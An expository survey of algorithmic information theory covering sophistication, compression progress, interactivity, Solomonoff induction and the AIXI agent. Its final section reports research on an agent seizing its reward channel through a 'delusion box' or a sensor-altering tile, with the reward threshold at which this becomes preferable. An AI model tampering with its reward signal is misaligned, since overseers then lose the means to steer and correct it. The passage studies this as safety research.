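Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest residue that a set of limited complexity can leave. In the notation of *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022),

h_x(α) = min { log|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α },

with the logarithm rounded up.

A string x made of 1,000 coin flips followed by 1,000 zeros has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The set of all 2,000-bit strings has a very short description but leaves a residue of 2,000 bits, so the total is twice as long as it needs to be. The set of all 2,000-bit strings that end in 1,000 zeros takes a few more bits to describe but leaves a residue of only 1,000 bits, so the total matches K(x). Fixing the first 100 flips as well makes the set 100 bits more complex and the residue 100 bits shorter, so the total doesn't shrink. Fixing all 1,000 flips gives a set that contains only x, with a complexity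 of about 1,000 bits and no residue.

The curve therefore falls steeply as long as additional bits in the description of S express a real pattern. Once it meets the line on which K(S) + log|S| equals K(x), each additional bit in the set saves exactly one bit of residue. The complexity of the simplest set on that line is the sophistication of x. Formally, with an allowance of c bits,

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : S contains x and K(S) + log|S| ≤ K(x) + c }.

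The sophistication of the example string is only a few bits, enough to specify the lengths and the block of zeros. It is even smaller for 1,000 coin flips, because describing them as a member of the set of all 1,000-bit strings already gives the shortest possible total description. An agent that stores the flips raises the complexity of its memory by 1,000 bits but barely raises its sophistication, so sophistication mostly ignores noise.

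*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) reports that replacing finite sets with other kinds of model, or changing the criterion for choosing among them, gives essentially the same value. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* develops the version that uses computable functions instead of sets. One alternative criterion requires x to be typical of the set, meaning that its randomness deficiency is small. Typicality alone does not exclude irrelevant information. In *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of a random n-bit string x and the set of all n-bit strings except y, which is random and independent of x. Excluding y leaves x as typical as before but adds about n useless bits to the set's description. They also prove that if a set's description is k bits longer than its fit to x justifies, there is another set about k bits simpler that fits x at least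 as well, up to logarithmic terms.

Some strings have high sophistication. One example is a table of which programs halt, whose structure no simple set captures. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) compares n random bits with the table that records, for every program shorter than n bits, whether it halts. The table has 2^n − 1 entries, but its complexity is only about n, the same as that of the random bits, even though its structure is very complicated and theirs is trivial. Vitányi describes an extreme case in which all the information in a string is meaningful.

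Vereshchagin and Shen also show that the curve can take any shape that falls at a slope of −1 or steeper, provided that the shape has a short description. At one end of the range are strings with essentially only two explanations, the set of all strings of the same length and the string itself. If all but K(x) bits of such a string x are erased, a logarithmic amount of advice is enough to restore them, whichever bits were erased.

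### Why sophistication is hard to use

Randomized algorithms almost never output strings that have no simple good model. According to Vereshchagin and Shen, the probability of outputting an n-bit string with no good model among the sets of complexity up to α is at most about 2^(−α), apart from a factor polynomial in n. Levin's explanation is that these strings contain a lot of information about which programs halt, and that chance and computation rarely produce information about a fixed target.

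This is awkward for a theory of learning, because the residue includes any arbitrary facts that a learner needs to remember, not just useless noise. Suppose a source chooses a block of 500 random bits and repeats it 2,000 times. A learner who notices the repetition can predict everything that follows, but only by remembering the block. The set of all strings made of 2,000 copies of some 500-bit block is simple and leaves a residue of 500 bits, so the sophistication is small and the block counts as residue.

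A small change in the allowance c can also greatly change a string's sophistication. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many strings, increasing c by an amount on the order of log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of c rather than a single number.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that no proof can establish that a particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, and that the running time of the best programs for highly sophisticated strings grows faster than any computable function. It proposes epiplexity as a substitute measure for observers with limited computing time, and this measure belongs with the computable estimates discussed later. A program can compute increasingly tight upper bounds on the structure function, but there is no general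 way to tell when they are exact.

None of this helps with the agent that recognized π. The digits have a simple description whether or not anyone has found it, so their sophistication is the same before and after the discovery. Bennett's logical depth takes computation into account, but it is also a property of the data. It is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. Antunes and colleagues convert this time into bits by taking the length of the shortest program that runs at least as long, and they show that the result agrees with sophistication up to logarithmic changes in both the value and the allowance c. To register a discovery, a measure has to depend on the description the agent currently has, not only on the best possible one.

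### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, does this by giving the agent a compressor, a program that encodes its history as briefly as it can and that the agent keeps trying to improve. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that the compressor p needs for the history h, including the bits for any rules it uses. If the agent replaces the compressor p_old with p_new, its compression progress is

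C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h),

the number of bits saved on the same history. Newton's law of gravity is one of Schmidhuber's examples. It is short, and it greatly reduces the bits needed to record the motion of falling apples and other objects. He proposes to reward a curious agent for such savings.

Suppose an agent has recorded 2,000 bits from two sensors that observe the same coin, so every flip appears twice in a row. At first it stores all 2,000 bits literally. Once it discovers the duplication, it needs 1,000 bits for the flips and, say, 50 for the instruction to write each one twice. Its progress is 2,000 − 1,050 = 950 bits. If it later shortens the instruction to 40 bits, it gains another 10. After that, hardly any further progress is possible, because the flips are random.

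Schmidhuber insists on testing both compressors on the same data. In the example, the old compressor needed 1,000 bits when the history was only 1,000 bits long, and the new one needs 1,050 bits for the longer history. Comparing those two figures would make the discovery look like a loss of 50 bits.

Shannon surprise is log(1/p), where p is the probability the agent gave to an observation. Before the agent discovers that one sensor's reading duplicates the other's, each pair of readings carries 2 bits of surprise. Afterwards, the duplicate is certain and the pair carries 1 bit. Over another million flips, the surprise adds up to a million bits, but the agent makes no further progress.

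Schmidhuber illustrates the contrast with an agent that can look at a screen of white noise or stay in a dark room. The noise remains surprising and the darkness eventually stops being so, but the compressor can't improve on either. The earlier *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) applies the same idea to songs. A listener has nothing left to discover in a song just heard ten times in a row, and may find no pattern in one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm. The rewarding song lies somewhere between these, at a point that depends on the listener. Schmidhuber's evidence about human taste is anecdotal, and he proposes experiments to test whether people's enjoyment is greatest when their predictions improve fastest.

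Of the three agents, the one that stored coin flips makes no progress, while the one that recognized π saves almost 10,000 bits. The scheme does not cover the erasing agent, because Schmidhuber requires an agent to keep its whole history. He defends this requirement by estimating that half the storage capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second.

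An agent's total compression progress on a given history is at most the length of its initial description minus the Kolmogorov complexity of the history, up to a constant. An agent that always had the shortest possible description would therefore make no progress, while one that started with a very inefficient compressor could make a lot of progress without ending up with a better description than other agents. Compression progress measures how much an agent has improved since it started, rather than how much it knows.

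Some discoveries make a calculation faster without making its description shorter. To count these as progress, Schmidhuber offers a variant that measures a program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Halving the running time then counts as much as shortening the program by 1 bit, so a method that regenerates the history 1,024 times faster counts as 10 bits of progress.

An agent can compute its own progress if it uses a compressor that can actually run, but not if it uses K or sophistication. To do so, it has to run the old and new compressors on everything it has ever recorded, and by the time it has finished, the actions that led to the discovery may lie far in the past. Schmidhuber leaves open the problem of measuring progress accurately without frequent tests on the whole history.

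### Adaptation without an end

An agent in a world much larger than itself may never arrive at a final description of that world, because it can't store one. It might do better to keep adjusting a rough model to whatever it currently faces. Researchers call this the big world hypothesis. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes it by making the agent a finite part of an environment that can run any program. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white depending on its eight neighbors.

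They propose a measure of continuing adaptation called interactivity. The agent's behavior at each step consists of its input and its output. Its interactivity over the next T steps is

K(future behavior) − K(future behavior | past behavior),

where the future is those T steps, the past is everything before them, and the environment serves as the reference machine. This is the mutual information between the agent's past and its future. An agent that repeats one action forever has low interactivity because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random has a complex future, but its past does not help to describe it, so the difference is again close to zero. A high value requires behavior that is complex and yet follows from experience.

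Lewandowski and colleagues propose, as a speculative and philosophical thesis, that interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behavior. A simple case against this is an agent that endlessly repeats the same 1,000 random bits. The next 1,000 bits have a complexity of about 1,000, but anyone who has seen the past can copy them, so the interactivity is nearly 1,000 bits. Yet the agent doesn't adapt to anything, since it needs only a stored tape and a counter.

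They also argue that an agent's maximum interactivity lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, up to constants. They base the upper limit on the claim that a machine cannot generate behavior more complex than itself. This is convincing for the agent's outputs, but the definition of interactivity also includes inputs, which can be far more complex than a small agent. The upper limit is therefore best supported when the agent observes only what it has produced.

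Since K is uncomputable, the practical version of interactivity uses prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor of its future inputs and outputs. One copy of the predictor is frozen and another keeps learning while both predict the same stretch of future behavior. Interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. As in Schmidhuber's measure, an old and a new predictor are compared on the same data, but here the data are future rather than past. Once the predictor has learned a repeating agent's loop, the frozen copy predicts as well as the learning copy, so interactivity falls to zero.

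If the predictor stops learning, the score is zero by definition. If the agent stops changing how it chooses its actions, its behavior becomes regular enough for a fixed predictor to learn, and the score can also fall to zero. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an agent seeking interactivity should never stop learning.

In the interactivity experiments, the agent's only input is its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network chooses the next action and is trained to increase interactivity over the following ten steps, while a simple linear predictor learns to predict the actions. Networks whose layers only add and scale their inputs sustained their interactivity. They learned to produce a slowly changing wave that a fixed linear rule can predict for a short time, but predicting it for longer requires a rule that changes. Making these networks wider helped slightly,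 and making them deeper helped a great deal. Networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear element that sets negative values to zero, lost their interactivity and produced actions with no predictable pattern.

The comparison may reflect the training method more than the capacity to adapt. The networks had at most four layers, but training traces the effect of each adjustment through ten steps of prediction, so it effectively works through up to 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability could explain part of the difference. The agent also observes only its own actions, so the successful networks learned to follow a wave they had made themselves.

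## Prediction: complexity as the amount left to learn

Compression progress and interactivity compare a predictor with an earlier version of itself. One can also compare the predictor with an observer who knew from the start what process produced the data. The observer's advantage measures what the predictor had to learn. For Solomonoff induction, which predicts with the universal prior M, this advantage is never much more than the Kolmogorov complexity of the process.

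### A weighted average of hypotheses

After a sequence x, Solomonoff induction gives the next symbol a the probability M(xa)/M(x). Recall that M is also, up to a constant factor, a weighted average, or mixture,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

over all sources ν that a program can approximate from below. (A source is an environment in which the learner's actions make no difference.) From here on, M stands for the mixture itself.

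Each source ν is a hypothesis with a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)). Predicting with a mixture means averaging all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current weights (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). When a symbol arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave the symbol and divides the result by the probability the mixture gave the symbol. For example, if a hypothesis gave the symbol a probability of 0.8 and the mixture gave it 0.4, the hypothesis's weight doubles.

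The log loss of a prediction is the Shannon surprise, log(1/p), at the symbol that came. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities inside them, so a predictor that uses ν loses log(1/ν(x)) bits in total on the sequence x. If μ is the true source, the learner's excess loss over an observer who predicts with μ is

log(1/M(x)) − log(1/μ(x)) = log(μ(x)/M(x)).

M(x) is at least as large as any single term of its sum, including 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), so

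log(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ).

This is the earlier bound on the extra bits needed to encode data without knowing their source, applied to prediction. It holds for every sequence of any length, and so also for the average over the sequences that μ produces. On a single sequence, M can lose less than μ. If a fair coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, M soon gives heads a high probability, while an observer who knows the coin is fair goes on losing 1 bit per flip. On average, though, no predictor does better than the true probabilities. Ebtekar and colleagues use this to extend the bound to every predictor, computable or not. If μ produces the data, none has an expected loss more than about K(μ) bits below that of M.

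Suppose K(μ) = 100. The true source then starts with a weight of 2^(−100), less than one part in 10^30. By the update rule, its weight doubles each time the learner's excess loss grows by 1 bit. No weight can exceed 1, so the excess never passes 100 bits, however long the sequence is. When the weight has reached 2^(−40), for example, the learner has lost 60 bits more than the observer, and the excess can grow by at most 40 more.

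The loss that the learner shares with the observer has no such limit. On a million flips of the biased coin from the earlier example, both lose about 469,000 bits, and the learner loses at most a few dozen bits more than the observer. Excess loss therefore excludes the loss due to noise.

The learner cannot find out how much of its 100 bits remains, because it does not know which hypothesis is true and K is uncomputable. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that even someone who has a program for the sequence may not have the best bound, because there might be a shorter one.

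### From lost bits to wrong guesses

Solomonoff stated his own result in terms of squared errors. For binary sequences, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives it as

Σ E[(M(0|past) − μ(0|past))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant,

where the sum runs over all time steps, E is the average over the sequences that μ produces, and ln 2 is about 0.693. When the sequence is deterministic, the bound follows from the inequality (1 − a)² ≤ ½ ln(1/a), where a is the probability M gave to the correct symbol. Summing the right-hand side over all steps gives half the total log loss, converted from bits to natural units by the factor ln 2.

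If K(μ) = 100, the sum is at most about 35, ignoring the constant. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so on average fewer than 3,500 predictions in an endless sequence are off by 0.1 or more.

The learner can predict the next symbol by naming the one to which M gives the higher probability. On a sequence generated by a 100-bit program, it then makes at most about 139 mistakes, by a bound of 2 ln 2 mistakes per bit in Leike's thesis. If the source is instead noisy, with K(μ) = 100 and a probability of 0.9 for one of the two symbols at every step, even an observer who knows μ guesses wrong about 100,000 times in a million. Hutter's general bound on the learner's expected number of additional mistakes contains the square root of the observer's total, and here it allows about 5,400. Leike shows that the square root matters only when the source's probabilities come close to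 1/2. If they always stay at least 0.4 away, as here, the learner makes at most about 173 additional mistakes on average.

The source does not strictly have to be computable. Leike considers a coin whose probability of heads is an incomputable number. No program describes the coin exactly, so its complexity is infinite and the total excess loss grows without limit. But the mixture includes coins with every rational bias, including biases arbitrarily close to the true one, so the excess loss per flip still tends to zero.

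### When the errors come

K(μ) limits the learner's total loss but not when that loss occurs. For example, a source might print a billion zeros and then follow a complicated rule. The number one billion has a short description, so most of the 100 bits could describe the rule. The learner would then make a billion almost faultless predictions before incurring most of its loss.

Some doubt remains even about a sequence that has been perfectly regular so far. It could still follow its pattern up to some later position t and then break it. Describing a sequence that does this takes only about K(t) bits more than describing the pattern, so M gives a break at t a probability of at least about 2^(−K(μ)−K(t)). The doubt is therefore larger at positions with unusually short descriptions, such as 2^(2^20), than at most positions nearby. Leike calls the convergence of M fast because the mistakes are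 few, and slow because the doubt repeatedly rises above any computable function that tends to zero.

The learner also need not end up with a single hypothesis. Suppose the data begin with a 1, and a false hypothesis ν agrees with μ about every sequence that begins with a 1 but not about those that begin with a 0. After the first symbol, ν and μ make the same predictions forever, so the ratio of their weights never changes again. If ν has the shorter program, it may keep the larger weight without making the predictions worse. In Hutter's account the learner predicts with the mixture, whose probabilities converge to the true ones, and never picks out the true distribution.

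### Rivals instead of a true source

Using K(μ) as the amount to be learned requires deciding what the source is. The earlier source, which chooses a block of 500 random bits and repeats it 2,000 times, can be described in two ways. If μ is the whole procedure, including the random choice, K(μ) is small, and even an observer who knows μ loses 500 bits on the first copy. If μ is the sequence with this particular block, K(μ) is about 500 and the observer loses nothing. The learner's total loss is the same in both cases, but the 500 bits count as noise in the first and as something learned in the second. Ebtekar and colleagues raise the same difficulty, noting that if several distributions seem plausible at first, the "true source" could be their mixture, the one that fits best, or a distribution that gives the actual data a probability of one.

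The bound also assumes that the data come from a computable source. Sterkenburg considers this an inductive assumption like any other, and a hard one to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, the computability restrictions that statisticians face do not apply to nature.

The regret theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues needs no source. It takes any data x and compares Solomonoff induction with a rival predictor whose code is p. Let q be the background information that the reference machine can look up. Then

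loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ MI^q(p:x) + a constant,

where MI^q(p:x) is, as before, the information in p about x, given q.

The proof uses the fact that a machine that can read p can run the rival. The universal prior with access to p therefore gives x at least a fixed fraction of the rival's probability. Adding access to q lowers the prior's probability for x by at most a constant factor, so the rival's probability is at most a constant times M^(p,q)(x). Dividing by M^q(x) and taking logarithms gives the theorem, because MI^q(p:x) is defined as log(M^(p,q)(x)/M^q(x)).

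A rival can win by about 1,000 bits if its code contains 1,000 patternless bits of the test data, but a gigabyte of unrelated random text in its code gains it nothing beyond the constant. A bound based on the complexity of the rival's code would have allowed a lead of eight billion bits in the second case. Clever programming cannot create information about the data, so the engineer described earlier cannot expect her predictor to win by much if she knows nothing about the data beyond q.

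### Nineteen numbers

Ebtekar and colleagues offer the theorem as a reply to the no-free-lunch problem. Their example uses functions that map each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Someone has observed that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and wants to predict f(0). These observations fit 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible values of f(0) occurs in the same number of them. A learner that gives all functions equal weight therefore has a loss of log 19, or about 4.2 bits, on every new value, no matter how many it has seen.

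Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the function

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19, fits the observations equally well and gives f(0) = 9. Statistical learning theory recommends choosing from a small class of functions, because a large class can fit almost anything by accident. This doesn't decide the matter. The functions of the form ax + b include f₁, and there are 361 of them. The functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b include f₂, and there are 361 of those too. The second class looks contrived, but the theory only takes its size into account.

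Experience with earlier problems does not help either. A list of solved problems is itself a function from each problem's number to its solution, so the same count applies to its next value. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right answer to that day's input. If every function is equally common at first, the creatures that survive the inputs 4, 8 and 11 have a 1 in 19 chance of surviving a new input on the fourth day. Selection improves on chance only if some functions are more common than others in the first generation.

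The bias in Solomonoff induction is toward short programs. The traditional defense is that simple explanations are more likely to be true. Ebtekar and colleagues find this inadequate, because one can present any prior as a preference for simplicity by choosing a suitable language. They argue instead from the information available to a predictor's designer. A short program can settle on f₁ after seeing only f(4) = 4. To identify f₂ before seeing all three observations, a program would already need to contain equivalent information. The learner may do badly if f₂ is true, but so will any rival that someone could actually have written beforehand.

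The theorem is of limited use for an example this small, because the constant could well be larger than the 81 bits needed for a table of all 19 values. Leike observes that no finite-time guarantee can hold on all reference machines, because the constant depends on the machine. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that one can choose a machine that keeps the constants small. But then the preference for 0 over 9 comes partly from that choice.

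### How far the reply goes

Ebtekar and colleagues name Sven Neth, Daniel Herrmann and Tom Sterkenburg among the critics of Solomonoff induction as a standard for all inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg sets out an argument much like theirs before criticizing it. He compares it with Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction, which concedes that induction may fail and claims only that it succeeds whenever success is possible. He proves that the loss of a mixture of predictors on any sequence exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most log(1/w), where w is that predictor's starting weight. If people can only use computable predictors, a mixture of all of them would seem to be the best anyone could want.

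Sterkenburg objects that this mixture is not computable, even though the argument for it restricts the possible methods to those that a computer can run. Hilary Putnam argued that no computable predictor could take its place, because for each one there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is an idealization that assumes unlimited computing time. This weakens their reply to the no-free-lunch problem. The theorem limits how far any practical predictor can outperform the ideal, but it does not guarantee that a particular practical predictor comes close to it. Their reply also requires a physical assumption, that the people who design predictors are computable processes. This is weaker than assuming that all data has a computable source, but it is the same kind of assumption.

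The theorem also does not explain why prediction ever works. If the data were pure noise, Solomonoff induction would lose about a bit per symbol, accessible predictors would do no better, and the theorem would still hold. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure the ideal predictor will be accurate. They have shown that if some accessible predictor does well on the data, Solomonoff induction does nearly as well or better. This leaves Sterkenburg's position on the problem of induction largely intact.

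The theorem also covers only log loss, under which an uncertain predictor can hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. A predictor that has to name the next bit cannot hedge, and for any fixed way of turning M into guesses, there is a sequence on which every guess is wrong. Either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time on that sequence, although the code for either contains almost no information about it. Constructing the sequence requires values of M that no program can compute, so Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it would arise naturally, and they speculate that a modified bound could cover other losses. When the source is computable and the learner's guesses do not affect the data, Hutter's bound on mistakes already rules out such a failure on average.

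## AIXI: an agent whose reward is a number

Solomonoff induction predicts data that the learner does not affect. An agent also has to act, and its actions affect what it sees next. AIXI predicts its percepts with a version of the universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Hutter builds the model in three steps. In a known deterministic environment, an agent with unlimited computing time can compute the result of every course of action and take the best one. In a known noisy environment, it can compute the average result of each course. When the environment is unknown, Hutter replaces its true probabilities with a complexity-weighted mixture of all environments that programs can express. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in this mixture, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history.

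### The equation from the inside out

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes a slightly simplified version of the model in one line. At step k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_eₖ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_q 2^(−length of q).

Here eₖ is the percept at step k, rₖ is the reward it contains, and m is the agent's last step. The last sum covers every program q that outputs the percepts e₁ to eₘ when it receives the actions a₁ to aₘ. "Arg max" means the action that makes the rest of the expression largest.

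Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. At step k, a program enters the sum only if, given the earlier actions, it reproduces the earlier percepts exactly. A single wrong percept removes it permanently. Hutter describes AIXI's learning as this process of elimination. A remaining program's weight never changes, but its share of the total weight grows as other programs are eliminated. The equation doesn't divide by the total weight because it is the same for every possible next action, so dividing wouldn't change which action is best.

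The bracket adds up the rewards of one possible future, from step k to step m. It leaves out rewards already received, since no action can change them.

The alternating sums and maxima are easiest to follow backward from the end of the agent's life. For each action it could take at the last step, m, the agent averages the reward over the possible percepts, then keeps the action with the highest average. This gives a value to every history that could precede the last action. One step earlier, the agent averages those values over the percepts and again keeps the best action, and it continues back to the present. It averages over percepts, rather than maximizing, because it controls only its actions. Hutter compares the procedure to minimax search in games, where the opponent's best reply takes the place of the average. With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, there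 are about a million possible futures over ten steps.

The horizon is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Here the agent looks ahead to step m. In chess with a reward only at the end, an agent that considered only the next reward would have nothing to guide most of its moves. Hutter adds that it would play very badly even if it received rewards for the pieces on the board. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give a simpler case. A child at a playground can rest for a small reward or climb a slide for none. Sliding down at the next step gives 16 times the reward of resting at that step, but an agent with a horizon of one step never climbs.

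### Two environments

Suppose only two programs are consistent with the history, a 3-bit program for environment A and a 5-bit program for environment B. Their weights are therefore 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 as shares of the total. The action "left" gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. The action "right" gives a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B.

An agent that goes left at all m steps earns 0.5m. If it tries right first, the reward reveals which environment it is in. In A it earns nothing on the first step and then goes left for the other m − 1 steps. In B it keeps going right and earns m. The average is

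0.8 × 0.5(m − 1) + 0.2 × m = 0.6m − 0.4.

Trying right earns more than the 0.5m from staying left only if m exceeds 4. With four steps, both courses earn 2 on average. With ten, trying right earns 5.6 and staying left earns 5. An agent that knew the environment from the start would earn 0.6m on average, which is 0.4 more than an agent that has to try right to find out.

The calculation works only because the second action can depend on the first percept. If the agent had to choose all its actions in advance, going right once and then left would earn 0.2 + 0.5(m − 1), which is 0.3 less than staying left, however long the agent lived. Going right more often would be worse, so the agent would never explore.

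The lengths of the two programs determine how many steps AIXI needs ahead of it for exploration to be worthwhile. Going right gains 0.5 at each of m steps in B, while trying it once loses 0.5 in A. Trying right is therefore worthwhile if m exceeds the ratio of the two weights, 2^(5−3) = 4. Each additional bit in B's program doubles this threshold. If B's program had 23 bits, AIXI would try right only with more than a million steps ahead of it.

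With four steps or fewer, the agent may go left until it dies. Going left gives the same reward in both environments, so the agent's beliefs stay at 0.8 and 0.2. If it is in B, it never finds out that it could have received twice as much reward.

### What kind of number the reward is

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, a field named for the reward, or reinforcement, that follows an action. Hutter assumes that the reward lies between zero and some maximum, which ensures that its expected value exists.

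The number comes from outside the agent. Hutter's practical reason is that humans will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal that understands no language. The animal's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always wants more treats, but flexible in the broader sense that the trainer can give treats for any trick.

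AIXI has to predict its rewards as it predicts everything else it perceives. The programs in its equation output observations and rewards together, and the equation doesn't specify what the rewards are for. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time and each of the other guesses a quarter of the time. If both coins have the same probability of landing heads, and that probability is above 2/3, "two" becomes the best guess. AIXI would have to learn both the coins' bias and the rule connecting guesses to dollars from past rounds.

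The size of a reward does not measure how many bits the agent has learned. In the example above, going right identifies the environment whether the reward is 0 or 1, while the reward of 0.5 for going left provides no information about it. Legg and Hutter also describe an environment with a complicated structure that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that discovered this structure would earn no more than one that did nothing.

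AIXI's rule for choosing actions never changes either. The agent stores its whole history, which determines which programs remain and how much weight each has. When AIXI goes right, receives 0 and goes left from then on, it is applying the same equation to a longer record. If its state is just this record, K(after|before) measures the information in the newly recorded actions and percepts, including noise.

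### Complexity no longer limits the cost of learning

K(μ) limits a predictor's total excess loss, but Hutter gives two examples in which it does not limit the reward an agent loses.

In one example, the agent's first action leads irrevocably to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. The two possible environments differ only in which action leads where, and both have short descriptions. Whichever action an agent without prior knowledge picks, it ends up in hell in one of the environments. More intelligence would not help, because the information it needs arrives only after the choice.

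In the other, only one action earns a reward. Suppose there are about a million actions and the correct one has no short description, so that identifying it takes about 20 bits. An agent that tries them in turn may fail almost a million times. A predictor makes at most about 28 mistakes on a binary sequence with a 20-bit program, by the bound given earlier. The predictor sees the correct symbol after each wrong guess, whereas the agent learns only that one more action was wrong. In general, the agent can make as many as about 2^K(μ) errors.

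Hutter points out that the situation improves if the agent's observations contain information about the environment. The relevant quantity is then K(μ|history), the complexity that remains given what the agent has already seen. If a teacher's hint supplies 15 of the 20 bits, about 32 candidates are left. So K(μ) still measures how much there is to find out about the environment, but how hard that is to find out depends on how the information reaches the agent.

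According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but no agent earns a higher average reward under the universal prior. Hutter also proves that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one. He treats this as a minimum requirement, and it still allows very bad behavior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some universal priors, called dogmatic, can keep AIXI from ever converging to the best actions.

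### A score for performance

Legg and Hutter turn the same average into a measure of intelligence. They define an agent's universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, the sum covers all computable environments μ with a total reward of at most 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. Simple environments count for more than complex ones. AIXI has the highest possible score, although neither AIXI nor the score is computable.

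The limit on total reward determines how to compare early and late success. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per step and another that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1 per step. After 100 steps the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at step 640. Which is better depends on how much the distant future matters, and Legg and Hutter did not want to settle that with an arbitrary constant. If each environment can give out a total reward of only 1, how it spreads that reward over time determines how much it matters when the agent succeeds.

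The two environments in the earlier example give two terms of the sum. If a life lasts ten steps and every reward is divided by 10, no total exceeds 1. An agent that always goes left earns 0.5 in each environment. With the weights 1/8 and 1/32, this adds about 0.078 to its score. An agent that tries right first earns 0.45 in A and 1 in B, which adds 0.0875.

Legg and Hutter check the measure against a series of simple agents. A random agent scores low because it exploits no regularities. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, since it does well only in environments that amount to chess, which have little weight. An agent that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than either. Using more of the history and planning two steps ahead each raise the score further. The exact order can depend on the reference machine, though Legg and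 Hutter expect this to matter little for natural choices of machine.

The score measures performance. Learning raises it because no agent starts out knowing which environment it is in, and faster learning raises it more because the agent loses less reward while it learns. But V(π, μ) contains only rewards, so an agent that happened to have a useful habit from the start would score as well as one that had acquired it. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence in replying to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. They do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table, provided that it succeeds in a wide range of environments. AIXI itself could be written as such a table, with one action for every possible history.

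Legg and Hutter similarly count information toward intelligence only if the agent can use it for some purpose. They ask whether a library would be intelligent under an old definition that included the knowledge a person possesses.

Good decisions can have bad results in a particular case. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes receives the note, so after a few rounds an intelligent player will always say yes. But in the thirteenth round, the man shoots the player for saying yes. Someone too dull to notice the pattern might have said no and survived. Averaging over many environments, with more weight on simple ones, keeps such accidents from dominating the score.

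### Seizing the reward channel

Designers use rewards to get an agent to do a task, but AIXI maximizes the reward number itself. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examine what happens if the agent can alter that number before receiving it. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and a program to the box. The box applies the program to each percept before the agent receives it. At first the program leaves percepts unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that sets every reward to 1.

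Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects per step if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most

p × r + (1 − p) × 1,

even if the agent earns the maximum when there is no box. The first figure is larger once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If honest work pays 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that there is one. If honest work pays 0.9, the threshold is about 91 percent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident. They present the reasoning as an argument, not a theorem, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that it falls short of a complete proof.

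Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to Dixon-Luinenburg (2020). A software demonstration, *AIXIjs* (2017), illustrates the problem with an agent on a grid where one tile lets it alter its sensors, so that every later reward reads about 10^16. Moving to that tile is rational almost by definition for an agent that maximizes rewards. The demonstration cannot show how often real environments would let an agent alter its rewards in this way.

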